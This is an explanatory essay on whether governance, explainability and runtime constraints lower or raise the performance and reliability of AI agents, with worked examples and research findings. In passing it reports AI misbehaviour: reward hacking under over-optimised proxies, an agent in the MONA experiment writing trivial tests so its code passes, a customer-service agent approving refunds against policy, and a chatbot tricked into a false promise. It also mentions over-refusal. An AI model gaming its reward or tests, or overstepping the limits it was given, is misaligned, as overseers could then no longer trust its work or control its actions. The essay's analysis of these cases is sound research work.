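# Do governance and explainability hold AI systems back or make them work better?

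## What the dispute is about

AI governance is the set of rules, limits, checks and reviews that people who build or deploy an AI system place on it. For example, a bank might let software approve small loans but send large ones to a manager, or a laboratory might hold back a new model until its testers have finished. Each of these requirements is a constraint, meaning that it rules out some models, outputs or actions that would otherwise be available. Explainability is the demand that a person be able to understand why a system produced an output. It often acts as a constraint too, because people can understand some models far more easily than others.

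Some people think the constraints of governance and explainability reduce AI systems' performance, while others think they make the systems dependable enough for wide use. Much of the current argument is about agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by using tools such as files, databases or a browser. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it.

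### The cost view and the enabling view

The view that governance and explainability hold AI systems back starts from a logical argument. Adding a constraint removes options, and the best remaining option can match the best original one but never beat it. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) sets out this argument for predictive models but disputes much of what people infer from it. People who think constraints hold systems back can still accept that some are worth having. They claim that each one leaves somebody worse off, often without that person noticing, because nobody records, for example, the diagnosis that a simpler model missed.

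Fazelpour cites the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that accuracy and reliability matter more in healthcare than explainability, though Fazelpour adds that London's full position is more nuanced. The education company DeepLearning.AI expressed a version of the view about law in *Innovation Can't Win*, published after the veto of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill on the safety of large models. It warned that restrictive laws tend to make technologists more cautious and less willing to experiment. The company favours regulating what people do with AI but objects to rules on the underlying technology.

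The enabling view starts from the failures that keep organisations from using AI systems. Suppose an agent does good work ninety-nine times in a hundred and something ruinous the other time. A sensible organisation will not use it. If a constraint blocks the ruinous action, the organisation can use the agent and gain the other ninety-nine results, which it would otherwise have gone without. A test score does not measure this gain, because it is calculated as if the system were already in use.

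Many of the people who say governance helps AI systems work better also sell it. Bain & Company, a consultancy that advises firms on AI programmes, writes that governance done right "isn't a brake applied after deployment". In Raconteur, an executive of the data-infrastructure company Hitachi Vantara says governance lets companies take their hands off the wheel, and the article's author is an investor and AI adviser. They may still be right, but their commercial interests are a reason to look for the same claim elsewhere. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, has no such product to sell. Its *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech* says that governance supports responsible innovation, but acknowledges that trying to write perfect legislation from the start slows innovation.

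A buyer's account is more telling. According to iTnews' *Journey Beyond finds safer path to customer AI with agentic agents* (2026), the technology chief of an Australian tourism company once tricked a trial chatbot into promising that visitors to a safari park would see a tiger. She had asked it to suppose that a zebra equals a tiger. The company now runs four customer-facing agents that keep to defined tasks and approved data and pass unanswered questions to staff. It plans to add six more this year. The company set these limits before expanding, though this is one firm's account of its own choice.

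Developers also have interests at stake, since rules on models apply to them. Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the choice between over-regulation and no regulation a false one and proposes voluntary audits that an independent body would verify.

Bain accepts more of the view that governance holds AI back than its slogan suggests. It calls ordinary corporate governance too slow for AI work and its approvals too sequential. By its rule of thumb, building an agent is about 20% of the work, testing it 60% and monitoring it 20%. If that is right, testing and monitoring take up four fifths of the effort, which is a lot even where they are worthwhile.

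The two views are partly compatible, because one concerns the best performance a system could reach and the other concerns how much work people will give it. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found both considerations in the same teams. From 20 case studies and a survey covering 86 deployed systems, they concluded that organisations "deliberately trade capability for controllability to maintain reliability". People still disagree about which constraints have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks, and that depends heavily on where the constraints act.

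### Four places where a constraint can act

Governance and explainability requirements can limit the form of the model. A lender may insist on a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, so that any loan officer can redo the sum. This rules out more complicated models before anyone has trained one. The exclusion can also be indirect. Fazelpour notes that a hospital that needs trustworthy margins of error will lean towards simpler models, because the methods for computing those margins rest on firmer theory when the model is simple.

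**Training.** A builder can leave the form alone and change what the model learns to do. For example, a support assistant for a customer referral scheme may see the inviter's bonus in the company's records while it is talking to the invited friend. Repeating the figure would be truthful but against the rules. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes adding a compliance score to the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase, so that a reply that broke a rule earned less even if the evidence supported every statement in it. The resulting model made fewer unsupported claims but did worse on the paper's measure of intent match. The capability a model loses when developers train it to be safe or to follow instructions is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. One familiar form is over-refusal, in which a system refuses or blocks something acceptable.

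A runtime check tests an agent's input, output or proposed action while the agent is working. In a developer example from OpenAI, an agent can choose the tool that cancels a customer's order, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the step. When a check on a request is automated, a developer can make the agent wait for it, which adds delay, or run both at once, in which case the agent may start work that the check then stops.

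**The organisation's decisions about release.** A shop might test a new customer-service agent without access to real accounts until it reaches minimum scores for consistency and predictability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues suggest this arrangement in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and compare it to aircraft certification.

These drawbacks differ in scope and duration. A scorecard affects every decision the lender makes with it, whereas an approval step affects only the actions that trigger it. Holding back a release withholds all of the system's benefits during the delay, but has no further effect if the system passes unchanged.

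### What a constraint can raise or lower

"Performance" is too loose a word for this dispute because it can mean either capability or reliability. Capability is the average share of tasks that a system completes under test conditions. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the system behaves, measured separately from that average. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent consistent if it does the same thing when run again, and robust if it keeps working despite a failed tool or a rephrased request. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Their deliberately narrow definition of safety covers how often the agent breaks set limits and how bad the consequences are.

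Two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks can differ in how predictably they fail. If one fails on every request in a foreign currency, a firm can send those requests to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The firm can't divide the work this way if the other agent fails at random. Capability scores don't measure this difference in reliability, which matters in practice. Rabanser and colleagues found that across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster.

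Stability means little unwanted change in behaviour between runs, over time and after updates. It overlaps with consistency but covers a longer period. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running beside new ones, because a newer model can break a workflow whose prompts and tests fit the old one. Fazelpour discusses how an update can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it worse on the cases where users had good reason to rely on it.

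Scalability is how well a system keeps working as demands on it grow, and people use the word for at least three kinds of growth.

- *Longer tasks.* If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and no error is ever repaired, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37%. A check that catches errors along the way therefore matters more as tasks lengthen.
- *More agents.* OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends getting as much as possible from one agent first. Dividing the work can help when instructions branch heavily or tools overlap, but it adds complexity and overhead.
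- *More deployments.* This covers more customers, more sites and more kinds of action. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent must collect attestations, or formal confirmations, from independent parties before it acts. An organisation can bring new kinds of action under the scheme without altering the agent. The cost of collecting attestations for every action, however, limits its use for routine work in high volume.

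### An agent that issues refunds

Requiring human approval for some of the refunds a customer-service agent pays can change several of these quantities at once. OpenAI lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, because it calls for judgement about exceptions, but says "authorizing large refunds" needs human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. Digital Today reports an IBM vice-president's account of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. That is an anecdote, but incorrect charges and refunds were also the most common violation in Rabanser and colleagues' simulated customer-service tests.

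Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. Of these, 900 are for $50 or less and average $30, and the other 100 are for more than $50 and average $300. The shop's AI agent decides 95% of each group correctly, and its only mistakes are paying refunds it should have refused. The shop then adds a limit, so that any request above $50 goes to a member of staff, who we assume for now makes no mistakes. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works with others.

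| | No limit | $50 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the agent alone | 950 | 855 |
| Correct decisions by agent and staff together | 950 | 955 |
| Money paid out wrongly | $2,850 | $1,350 |
| Requests that staff must handle | 0 | 100 |

Capability falls from 95% to 85.5% if a referral counts as an unfinished task. Safety improves because the amount wrongly paid falls by more than half and no single wrong payment can exceed $50. The agent and the staff together do slightly better than the agent did alone. This is the kind of case Fazelpour has in mind when arguing that a sacrifice in the model can be a gain for the whole system. If a correct referral counts as a success, capability does not fall. Part of the disagreement between the cost view and the enabling view comes from this choice of what to count.

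The result also depends on staff checking each referral carefully. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* warns that approval can become a routine click that adds delay without real oversight. If employees approve every referral without checking it, wrong payments return to at least $2,850 and the referrals only add delay. Growth would also make checking harder, because ten times the customers would mean 1,000 referrals a week.

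A badly designed limit can fail even when the agent follows it. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* describes a scenario in which an agent may pay up to $50 without review and a user asks for ten refunds of $50. Each payment is within the limit, but together they total $500. ITWeb therefore recommends controls on cumulative activity. It adds that the payment system itself must enforce a spending limit, because telling the agent about the limit offers little protection.

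If the shop judges the agent by how many complaints it closes, that count is a proxy, a measure that the system is optimised for and that stands in for what people want. The agent could score well by paying everyone who complains, even when the shop wouldn't want it to.

Tests of agents confirm that finishing a task and following the rules are separate achievements. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of 840 runs, but they also followed the required process in only 13.8%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) reports that on tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents broke none of the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but fully succeeded in only 66.8%.

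The kind of rule probably explains much of the difference. An agent can obey a prohibition by doing nothing, but *CXBench* also requires actions such as giving a legal notice or obtaining consent. A run also fails if the agent misses any requirement, however minor, and a language model makes some of the judgements.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. If the shop decided refunds with a short list of rules about dates, receipts and returned goods, an employee could trace any decision. Nobody can trace a large language model's decisions that way, but the agent can still give an explanation, such as "refused because the 30-day period had ended". An explanation is an account of an output, given to a person, and it may not match how the model produced that output. The period may have ended, but something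 else, perhaps the tone of the complaint, may have led to the refusal. One way to find out is to change only the date and see whether the answer changes.

The two demands have different drawbacks. Requiring an interpretable model narrows the choice of models, which may reduce accuracy. Fazelpour points out that many methods of explaining outputs afterwards work on any model, so they need not restrict the choice or conflict with accuracy. The explanations themselves are in doubt, however, and Fazelpour also cites findings that some of them made experts less vigilant about a system's output. Interpretability does not guarantee trust either, since people in another experiment lost confidence in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had made them.

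### How much governance an agent already has

An agent is governed when something outside the model limits or checks its actions. Almost all deployed agents have some such limits, so "governed" and "unconstrained" are better understood as the ends of a scale. OpenAI defines an agent as always operating within "clearly defined guardrails". In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The answers came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks and date from 2025, so the exact share may have changed.

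Experiments that compare an agent with and without governance are really comparing more governance with less. *CXBench*, by Yu and colleagues, has two modes. In one, the software around the agent submits a request only after the customer has confirmed the details; in the other, the agent submits it directly. In both modes, the agent has a fixed set of tools and a policy to follow.

More governance is not always more effective, either. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) added a written procedure of about 5,200 characters to the instructions of agents doing healthcare tasks. The procedure did not reliably help weaker models, while one sentence telling the agent to re-read every change it had saved raised successes from 2 in 20 to 4 in 20. On Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from Anthropic, the full procedure raised the success rate for obtaining insurers' approval for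 treatment from 24% to 40% of 25 cases. On some other strong models it did almost nothing. Johnson and Naimi call their findings exploratory, and two extra successes in twenty could easily be luck. Because their procedure was only text, it is also nearer the unconstrained end of the scale than a payment system that blocks payments above $50.

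## Why a constraint can lower or raise performance

The cost view's logical argument comes down to a simple inequality. Let F be the full set of models that a builder could choose from, and let S be the smaller set that meets some requirement, such as being simple enough for a loan officer to follow. Every model in S is also in F. So, for any measure of error:

lowest error in S ≥ lowest error in F

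The same reasoning applies to a choice between actions or outputs. But Fazelpour points out that many different models often come close to the best accuracy, and that a constraint reduces predictive accuracy only if it excludes all of them. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) measures that loss by finding the most accurate model at each level of interpretability. In its toy example, a formula estimates a child's age from height and weight. The best formula has a mean squared error of 0.25, but it subtracts for weight, so it estimates that the heavier of two equally tall children is younger. If a rule allowed only one measurement to keep the formula easy to follow, the correlations in the example imply that the best height-only formula would have an error of about 0.42, an increase of about 0.17.

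The inequality holds, but it compares the best model in each set on the chosen measure. In practice, builders have to find a good model with limited data and computing time, and the measure may differ from what people want or leave out the consequences of failures. Any of these can make a constrained system better in practice, and some can also make a constraint reduce performance more than the inequality suggests.

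### Limited data

A builder can measure how often a model is wrong on the training examples, but not how often it will be wrong in future. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) worked out what this means for interpretable models in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has judged each model interpretable or not without looking at the training examples, and that the builder then picks the permitted model with the fewest mistakes on those examples.

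The chosen model's expected error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the allowed set, and a constraint can't reduce it because it only removes models from that set. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model because the training examples were an imperfect sample. A constraint often reduces this part, since a smaller set contains fewer models that could fit the sample by luck. The constraint helps overall if it reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error.

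As an invented example, suppose the best flexible model is wrong 5% of the time and the best interpretable one 8%. Suppose also that with 500 training examples, estimation error adds 9 percentage points for the flexible models and 3 for the interpretable ones, and that this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, as its standard upper limit is.

| Training examples | Error with flexible models | Error with interpretable models |
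|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% + 9% = 14% | 8% + 3% = 11% |
| 2,000 | 5% + 4.5% = 9.5% | 8% + 1.5% = 9.5% |
| 50,000 | 5% + 0.9% = 5.9% | 8% + 0.3% = 8.3% |

The same constraint improves accuracy with 500 examples, makes no difference with 2,000 and reduces accuracy with 50,000. If one of the interpretable models had been wrong only 5% of the time, the constraint would have helped with 500 examples and made little difference with 50,000. Dziugaite and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why some earlier papers reported that interpretable models were less accurate and others reported that they were as accurate or better.

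The analysis is theoretical, and real flexible models can have less error than its upper limit. For example, when the best flexible model makes almost no mistakes, estimation error may shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples rather than to its square root, so the flexible model overtakes the interpretable one with fewer examples.

Any rule that narrowed the choice of models as much, without excluding the good ones, would bring the same benefit, whether or not anyone understood the chosen model. Someone who thinks constraints lower performance can reply that a builder with 500 examples should choose a simple model without being required to. That seems right for a careful builder, but a less careful one may not notice that a model fits its sample only by luck, because it will look excellent until someone tries it on new cases.

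### Imperfect search

Even with plenty of data, a builder may not find the best model in the set. A constraint can make the search easier. A builder with time to test 1,000 of a million settings will leave nearly all of them untested, but if a rule leaves only 1,000, she can test every one. She will probably end up with a better setting if the rule mostly removed bad ones.

A constraint can also make the search much harder, as Dziugaite and colleagues show with an example from logic. A lending rule might approve any applicant who meets every condition on at least one of three lists, such as "employed, no missed payments and no other loans". Such a rule is easy to read, but when there are many possible conditions, no known method can reliably find an accurate rule of this form in a reasonable time, even if a perfect one exists. Computer scientists generally believe that no such method is possible.

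The task becomes feasible if the builder accepts a longer rule, in which the applicant must pass many small tests, each of the form "this or that or the other". Any three-list rule can be rewritten this way without changing any decisions. But 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant allow 64,000 possible tests, so the result may be unreadable. The builder also needs more examples, because the number required grows with the cube of the number of facts instead of in proportion to it.

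The inequality implies that requiring the three-list form does not lower the best achievable performance here, because the best rule is available in both forms. In practice, the requirement reduces the amount of data needed but may leave the builder without a good rule.

### A proxy that differs from the goal

Builders often have to measure a model's error against a proxy for the outcome they care about. Fazelpour discusses healthcare systems that used patients' spending as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients. A model could predict spending more accurately without predicting need any better.

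Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human preferences. They ask people which of two answers is better, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The answers improve at first, but past a certain point the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

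*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a small example, in which a model can give three answers to a question. It gives a good answer with a true quality of 0.9 49% of the time, a mediocre one with a quality of 0.6 another 49% of the time, and a bad one with a quality of 0.4 the remaining 2%. The reward model scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, rating the bad answer highest because it overvalues a feature that answer happens to have.

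Now suppose the developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. The example's figures give these averages:

| Answers drawn | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Drawing four answers mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. If the number of draws rises to a hundred, the bad answer nearly always appears at least once, and it is chosen whenever it appears. Limiting the draws to four would therefore lower the score but produce much better answers.

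Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models of the time. Human judgements are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gold score R:

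R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started (the square root of the KL divergence). The constant α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how much the proxy's errors worsen them. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, in which the developer trains the model to earn reward, the formula was R = d(α − β log d). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score.

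Gao and colleagues also tested a common constraint, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In their experiment, it worked like stopping the training early. It could keep the model from going past the peak, but it didn't raise the peak. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The experiment also left out any gap between the answers people choose and what they want.

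Later work found the pattern elsewhere but showed that it isn't universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point for best-of-n and some similar methods. It can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which quality doesn't fall. If a proxy scores every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm.

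Performance can also start to fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger test of 320 questions, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

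Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that how tight the limit should be depends on how much preference data the developer has. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence the developer allows or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The KL limit should therefore grow with that logarithm, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by only a fixed amount. Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the results closely matched the predicted dependence on data. As in the 2022 work, they used a large reward model in place of people, and they have not yet tested the rule on models that developers actually train this way.

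Besides limiting how far a system optimises a bad proxy, it can help to restrict what the training rewards. In one experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write very simple tests, which made the second step trivial. The researchers then rewarded each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expected it to be later, so easy tests no longer brought the agent a reward in the next step. The constrained agents earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

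The researchers designed this two-step task to bring out the problem. They also acknowledge a potential drawback, since an agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't understand. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they thought the risks from those systems were limited.

### Failure costs that the objective leaves out

A proxy such as completion rate can rank most outcomes correctly even though a disaster counts as a single failure. Suppose an agent completes 960 of every 1,000 tasks, each worth $10, but in one of the 40 failures it deletes records that cost $20,000 to restore. With a rule against deleting anything, it completes only 900 tasks but never destroys records. The rule lowers the completion rate from 96% to 90%, but it turns a net loss of $10,400 into a gain of $9,000. In this invented example, the rule is worthwhile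 if the accident costs more than $600.

If the builder had included the $20,000 in the objective, the inequality would apply again, and the best unconstrained agent would do at least as well as the constrained one. But the builder would need to know how often the accident happens, and a test can miss it. An agent that causes it once in 1,000 tasks on average has about a 37% chance of getting through a 1,000-task test without causing it. A builder can ban deletion without knowing the rate, which is a good reason to prefer a ban when failures are rare and expensive.

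A constraint can also cause harm that the objective leaves out. Fazelpour describes lending models that must meet a fairness requirement by approving some applicants from a disadvantaged group who are unlikely to repay. If many of them default, their credit scores fall, which can widen the gap the requirement was meant to narrow.

### A checker on a 50-step task

When an agent works on long tasks, a useful constraint can easily become a harmful one. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the agent completes 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, of its tasks.

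A checker that catches and repairs 80% of the errors raises the success rate per step to 99.8%, and the agent then completes about 90.5% of its tasks. If the checker also wrongly blocks 1% of correct steps, and each block ends the task, the success rate per step is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8, or 98.81%, and the agent completes only about 55% of its tasks. The table also includes a better agent, which gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

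| | 99% agent | 99.9% agent |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| Checker repairs 80% of errors | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Checker also blocks 1% of correct steps | 55.0% | 59.9% |

The checker helps the first agent only if it blocks fewer than about 0.8% of correct steps. For the better agent, the limit is about 0.08%, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct steps to block. A checker that raised performance can therefore lower it once the developer improves the agent, even if nobody changes the checker.

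What happens after a block matters just as much. If a wrongly blocked step goes to a person who approves it, instead of ending the task, the success rate returns to about 90.5%, but the person answers about one unnecessary query for every two tasks.

Steps are not really independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models became less accurate at each step as tasks got longer, so 60.5% is probably too high for an agent that starts at 99% accuracy per step. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were still in the text they were working from. Larger models had the same problem, though letting a model reason before answering reduced it. A checker that corrects an error may therefore achieve less than the table suggests if it leaves the failed attempt in the agent's record. Removing that attempt could also prevent some later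 errors.

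## How to measure whether a constraint pays

Nobody can tell from a checker's design how many correct steps it will block. The builder has to run the agent with and without the checker, then compare the results. The same goes for approval steps, spending limits and most other constraints on agents.

### Running the comparison

Suppose the shop in the refund example wants to know whether its $50 limit is worth keeping. It can find out in six steps.

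1. *Fix the tasks and the model.* The shop collects past refund requests and decides the right outcome for each, which will sometimes be a refusal or a referral to staff. It uses one version of one model throughout, with the same tools and instructions. It also sets the minimum results it would accept before it runs anything, as Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues recommend in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).
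2. *Run every task with the limit and without it.* Nothing else changes between the two conditions.
3. *Repeat each task in both conditions.* An agent that succeeds once may fail at the same task the next time.
4. *Reword the requests and make some tools fail.* Customers write in fragments and payment systems time out, so an agent that copes with tidy requests may not cope with real ones.
5. *Count violations by severity.* The shop should also count the forbidden payments that the limit blocked. They did no harm, but they show what the agent would do if the limit failed.
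6. *Record what each condition costs.* This includes time, staff hours and tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge.

Because both conditions use the same tasks, the shop can compare results task by task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this generally, because it reduces noise without requiring more tasks. A hard task tends to be hard in both conditions, so its difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose the agent completes 80% of 500 tasks without the limit and 74% with it. If the shop had used different tasks in each condition, chance would typically move the six-point difference by about 2.7 points. If it used the same tasks, and the outcomes differed on only 10% of them, chance would typically move the difference by about 1.4 points.

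Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran paired comparisons on agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They ran each task three times and counted it as reliably solved only if all three runs succeeded. Let b be the number of tasks that became reliably solved under a constraint, and c the number that stopped being reliably solved. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses this quantity:

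(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the constraint made no difference, a value above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With b = 30 and c = 10, the value is 10, which is good evidence that the constraint helped. With b = 12 and c = 8, it is only 0.8.

One of their constraints removed the randomness with which a model picks each word. With it, a model called OpenCUA reliably solved a net 20 more tasks, while a version of another model, Qwen, reliably solved a net 20 fewer. When the researchers also made the agents follow a plan written in advance, OpenCUA kept its improvement and Qwen returned to about its original level. A builder who tested the constraint on one of these models would have learned little about its effect on the other.

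Some constraints also give the agent extra attempts, which the comparison has to account for. In another of their experiments, a simulated user explained what was wrong whenever an agent failed, and the agent could retry up to five times. The average success rate of the model Kimi 2.5 rose from 50.8% to 72.7%. But it reached 62.3% with the same retries and no explanation, so about half of the improvement came from trying again. A builder testing a checker that sends work back should also measure the success rate with retries alone.

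### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers report repeated runs with two measures. The share of tasks on which an agent succeeds at least once in k runs is called pass@k, and the share on which it succeeds in all k is called pass^k. If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and its runs are independent, the probabilities for that task are:

at least one success: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

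all successes: pᵏ

The gap between the two measures depends on how an agent's failures are spread over its tasks. Here are two invented agents that both succeed 80% of the time:

| | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | Has an 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least once in 5 runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| All 5 runs | 80% | 32.8% |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as showing whether retries can turn a failure into a success, and pass^k as showing whether success is reproducible. If a programmer reads every suggestion and can ask for another, pass@k may be the better guide, though retries take time and money. If the agent pays refunds unattended, pass^k matters more. A constraint that made the second agent in the table behave like the first would leave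 the average unchanged, but the shop could then give staff the 20% of tasks that always fail.

Real agents solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three runs rather than at least one.

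The gap also varies with the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in which they must decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop. GPT-6 Astra had the same score on both measures for the "stop" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on those and more reliable on the "go ahead" tasks. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts. An average over all three kinds would hide where a constraint might help.

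When a task earns a graded score instead of a pass or fail, someone must choose the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) recalculated its ranking of agents by pass^3 at several pass marks. The ranking barely changed near the chosen mark of 0.75 but changed more at 0.60 and 0.90. If a constraint shows a benefit at only one pass mark, it probably hasn't done much.

### Scoring the four kinds of reliability

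Success rates leave out much of what a constraint is meant to achieve. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, that cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

**Consistency.** Their measure of outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of

(2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of runs in which the agent completed that task. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. One that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. If the shop tests three requests and the agent succeeds five, four and zero times out of five, its outcome consistency is (1 + 0.36 + 1)/3, or about 0.79.

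An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so a constraint that blocked everything would too. The score is therefore only meaningful alongside the success rate. It also tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, so the tests with and without the constraint need the same number of runs.

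Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent took, the order it took them in and the resources it used. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

**Robustness** is the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. Rewording, tool faults and changes in data format each have a separate ratio. An agent that completes 80% of ordinary requests and 72% of reworded ones scores 0.9. If a constraint changed those figures to 74% and 70%, the score would rise to about 0.95 even though the agent completed fewer requests of both kinds. The shop should therefore look at the success rates as well as the ratio.

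For predictability, the agent states its confidence after each task. The main metric is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time. The first always reports 70% confidence and scores 0.79. The second reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and scores 0.97. The first agent's confidence is accurate on average (good calibration) but doesn't help anyone tell its successes from its failures (poor discrimination).

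**Safety.** The formula is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Low, medium and high severity violations have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a run with several violations gets the weight of its most severe one. Suppose 10 of 100 runs contain a violation, eight of low severity, one of medium and one of high. The average severity is (8 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1)/10 = 0.35, so the safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.965.

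An agent with 14 low-severity violations and no others would also score 0.965, although most shops would much prefer that agent. The shop therefore needs the counts at each severity level. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three groups into an overall score but leave safety out, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of data and introduced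 faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls.

Reliability rose slightly overall, mostly on τ-bench, and barely improved on GAIA. Consistency was a particular weakness. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

Recent models were much better calibrated, and the most capable ones broke the rules less often. Most models recovered well from tool faults, but many still had trouble when an instruction was reworded, especially on GAIA.

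Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination between the tasks a model got right and those it got wrong. On τ-bench, most models' confidence separated the two no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With the other models, a rule that sent low-confidence cases to staff would have achieved little.

The falling number of violations could support the view that better models will make constraints unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Their experiment can't settle whether governance helps, because it compared different models rather than the same model with and without a constraint. Developers may have trained the newer models to follow rules, but the researchers could not confirm this.

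The study also used only two benchmarks, which cover few of the jobs that agents do, and tested each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Where possible, the researchers turned off randomness in word choice, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

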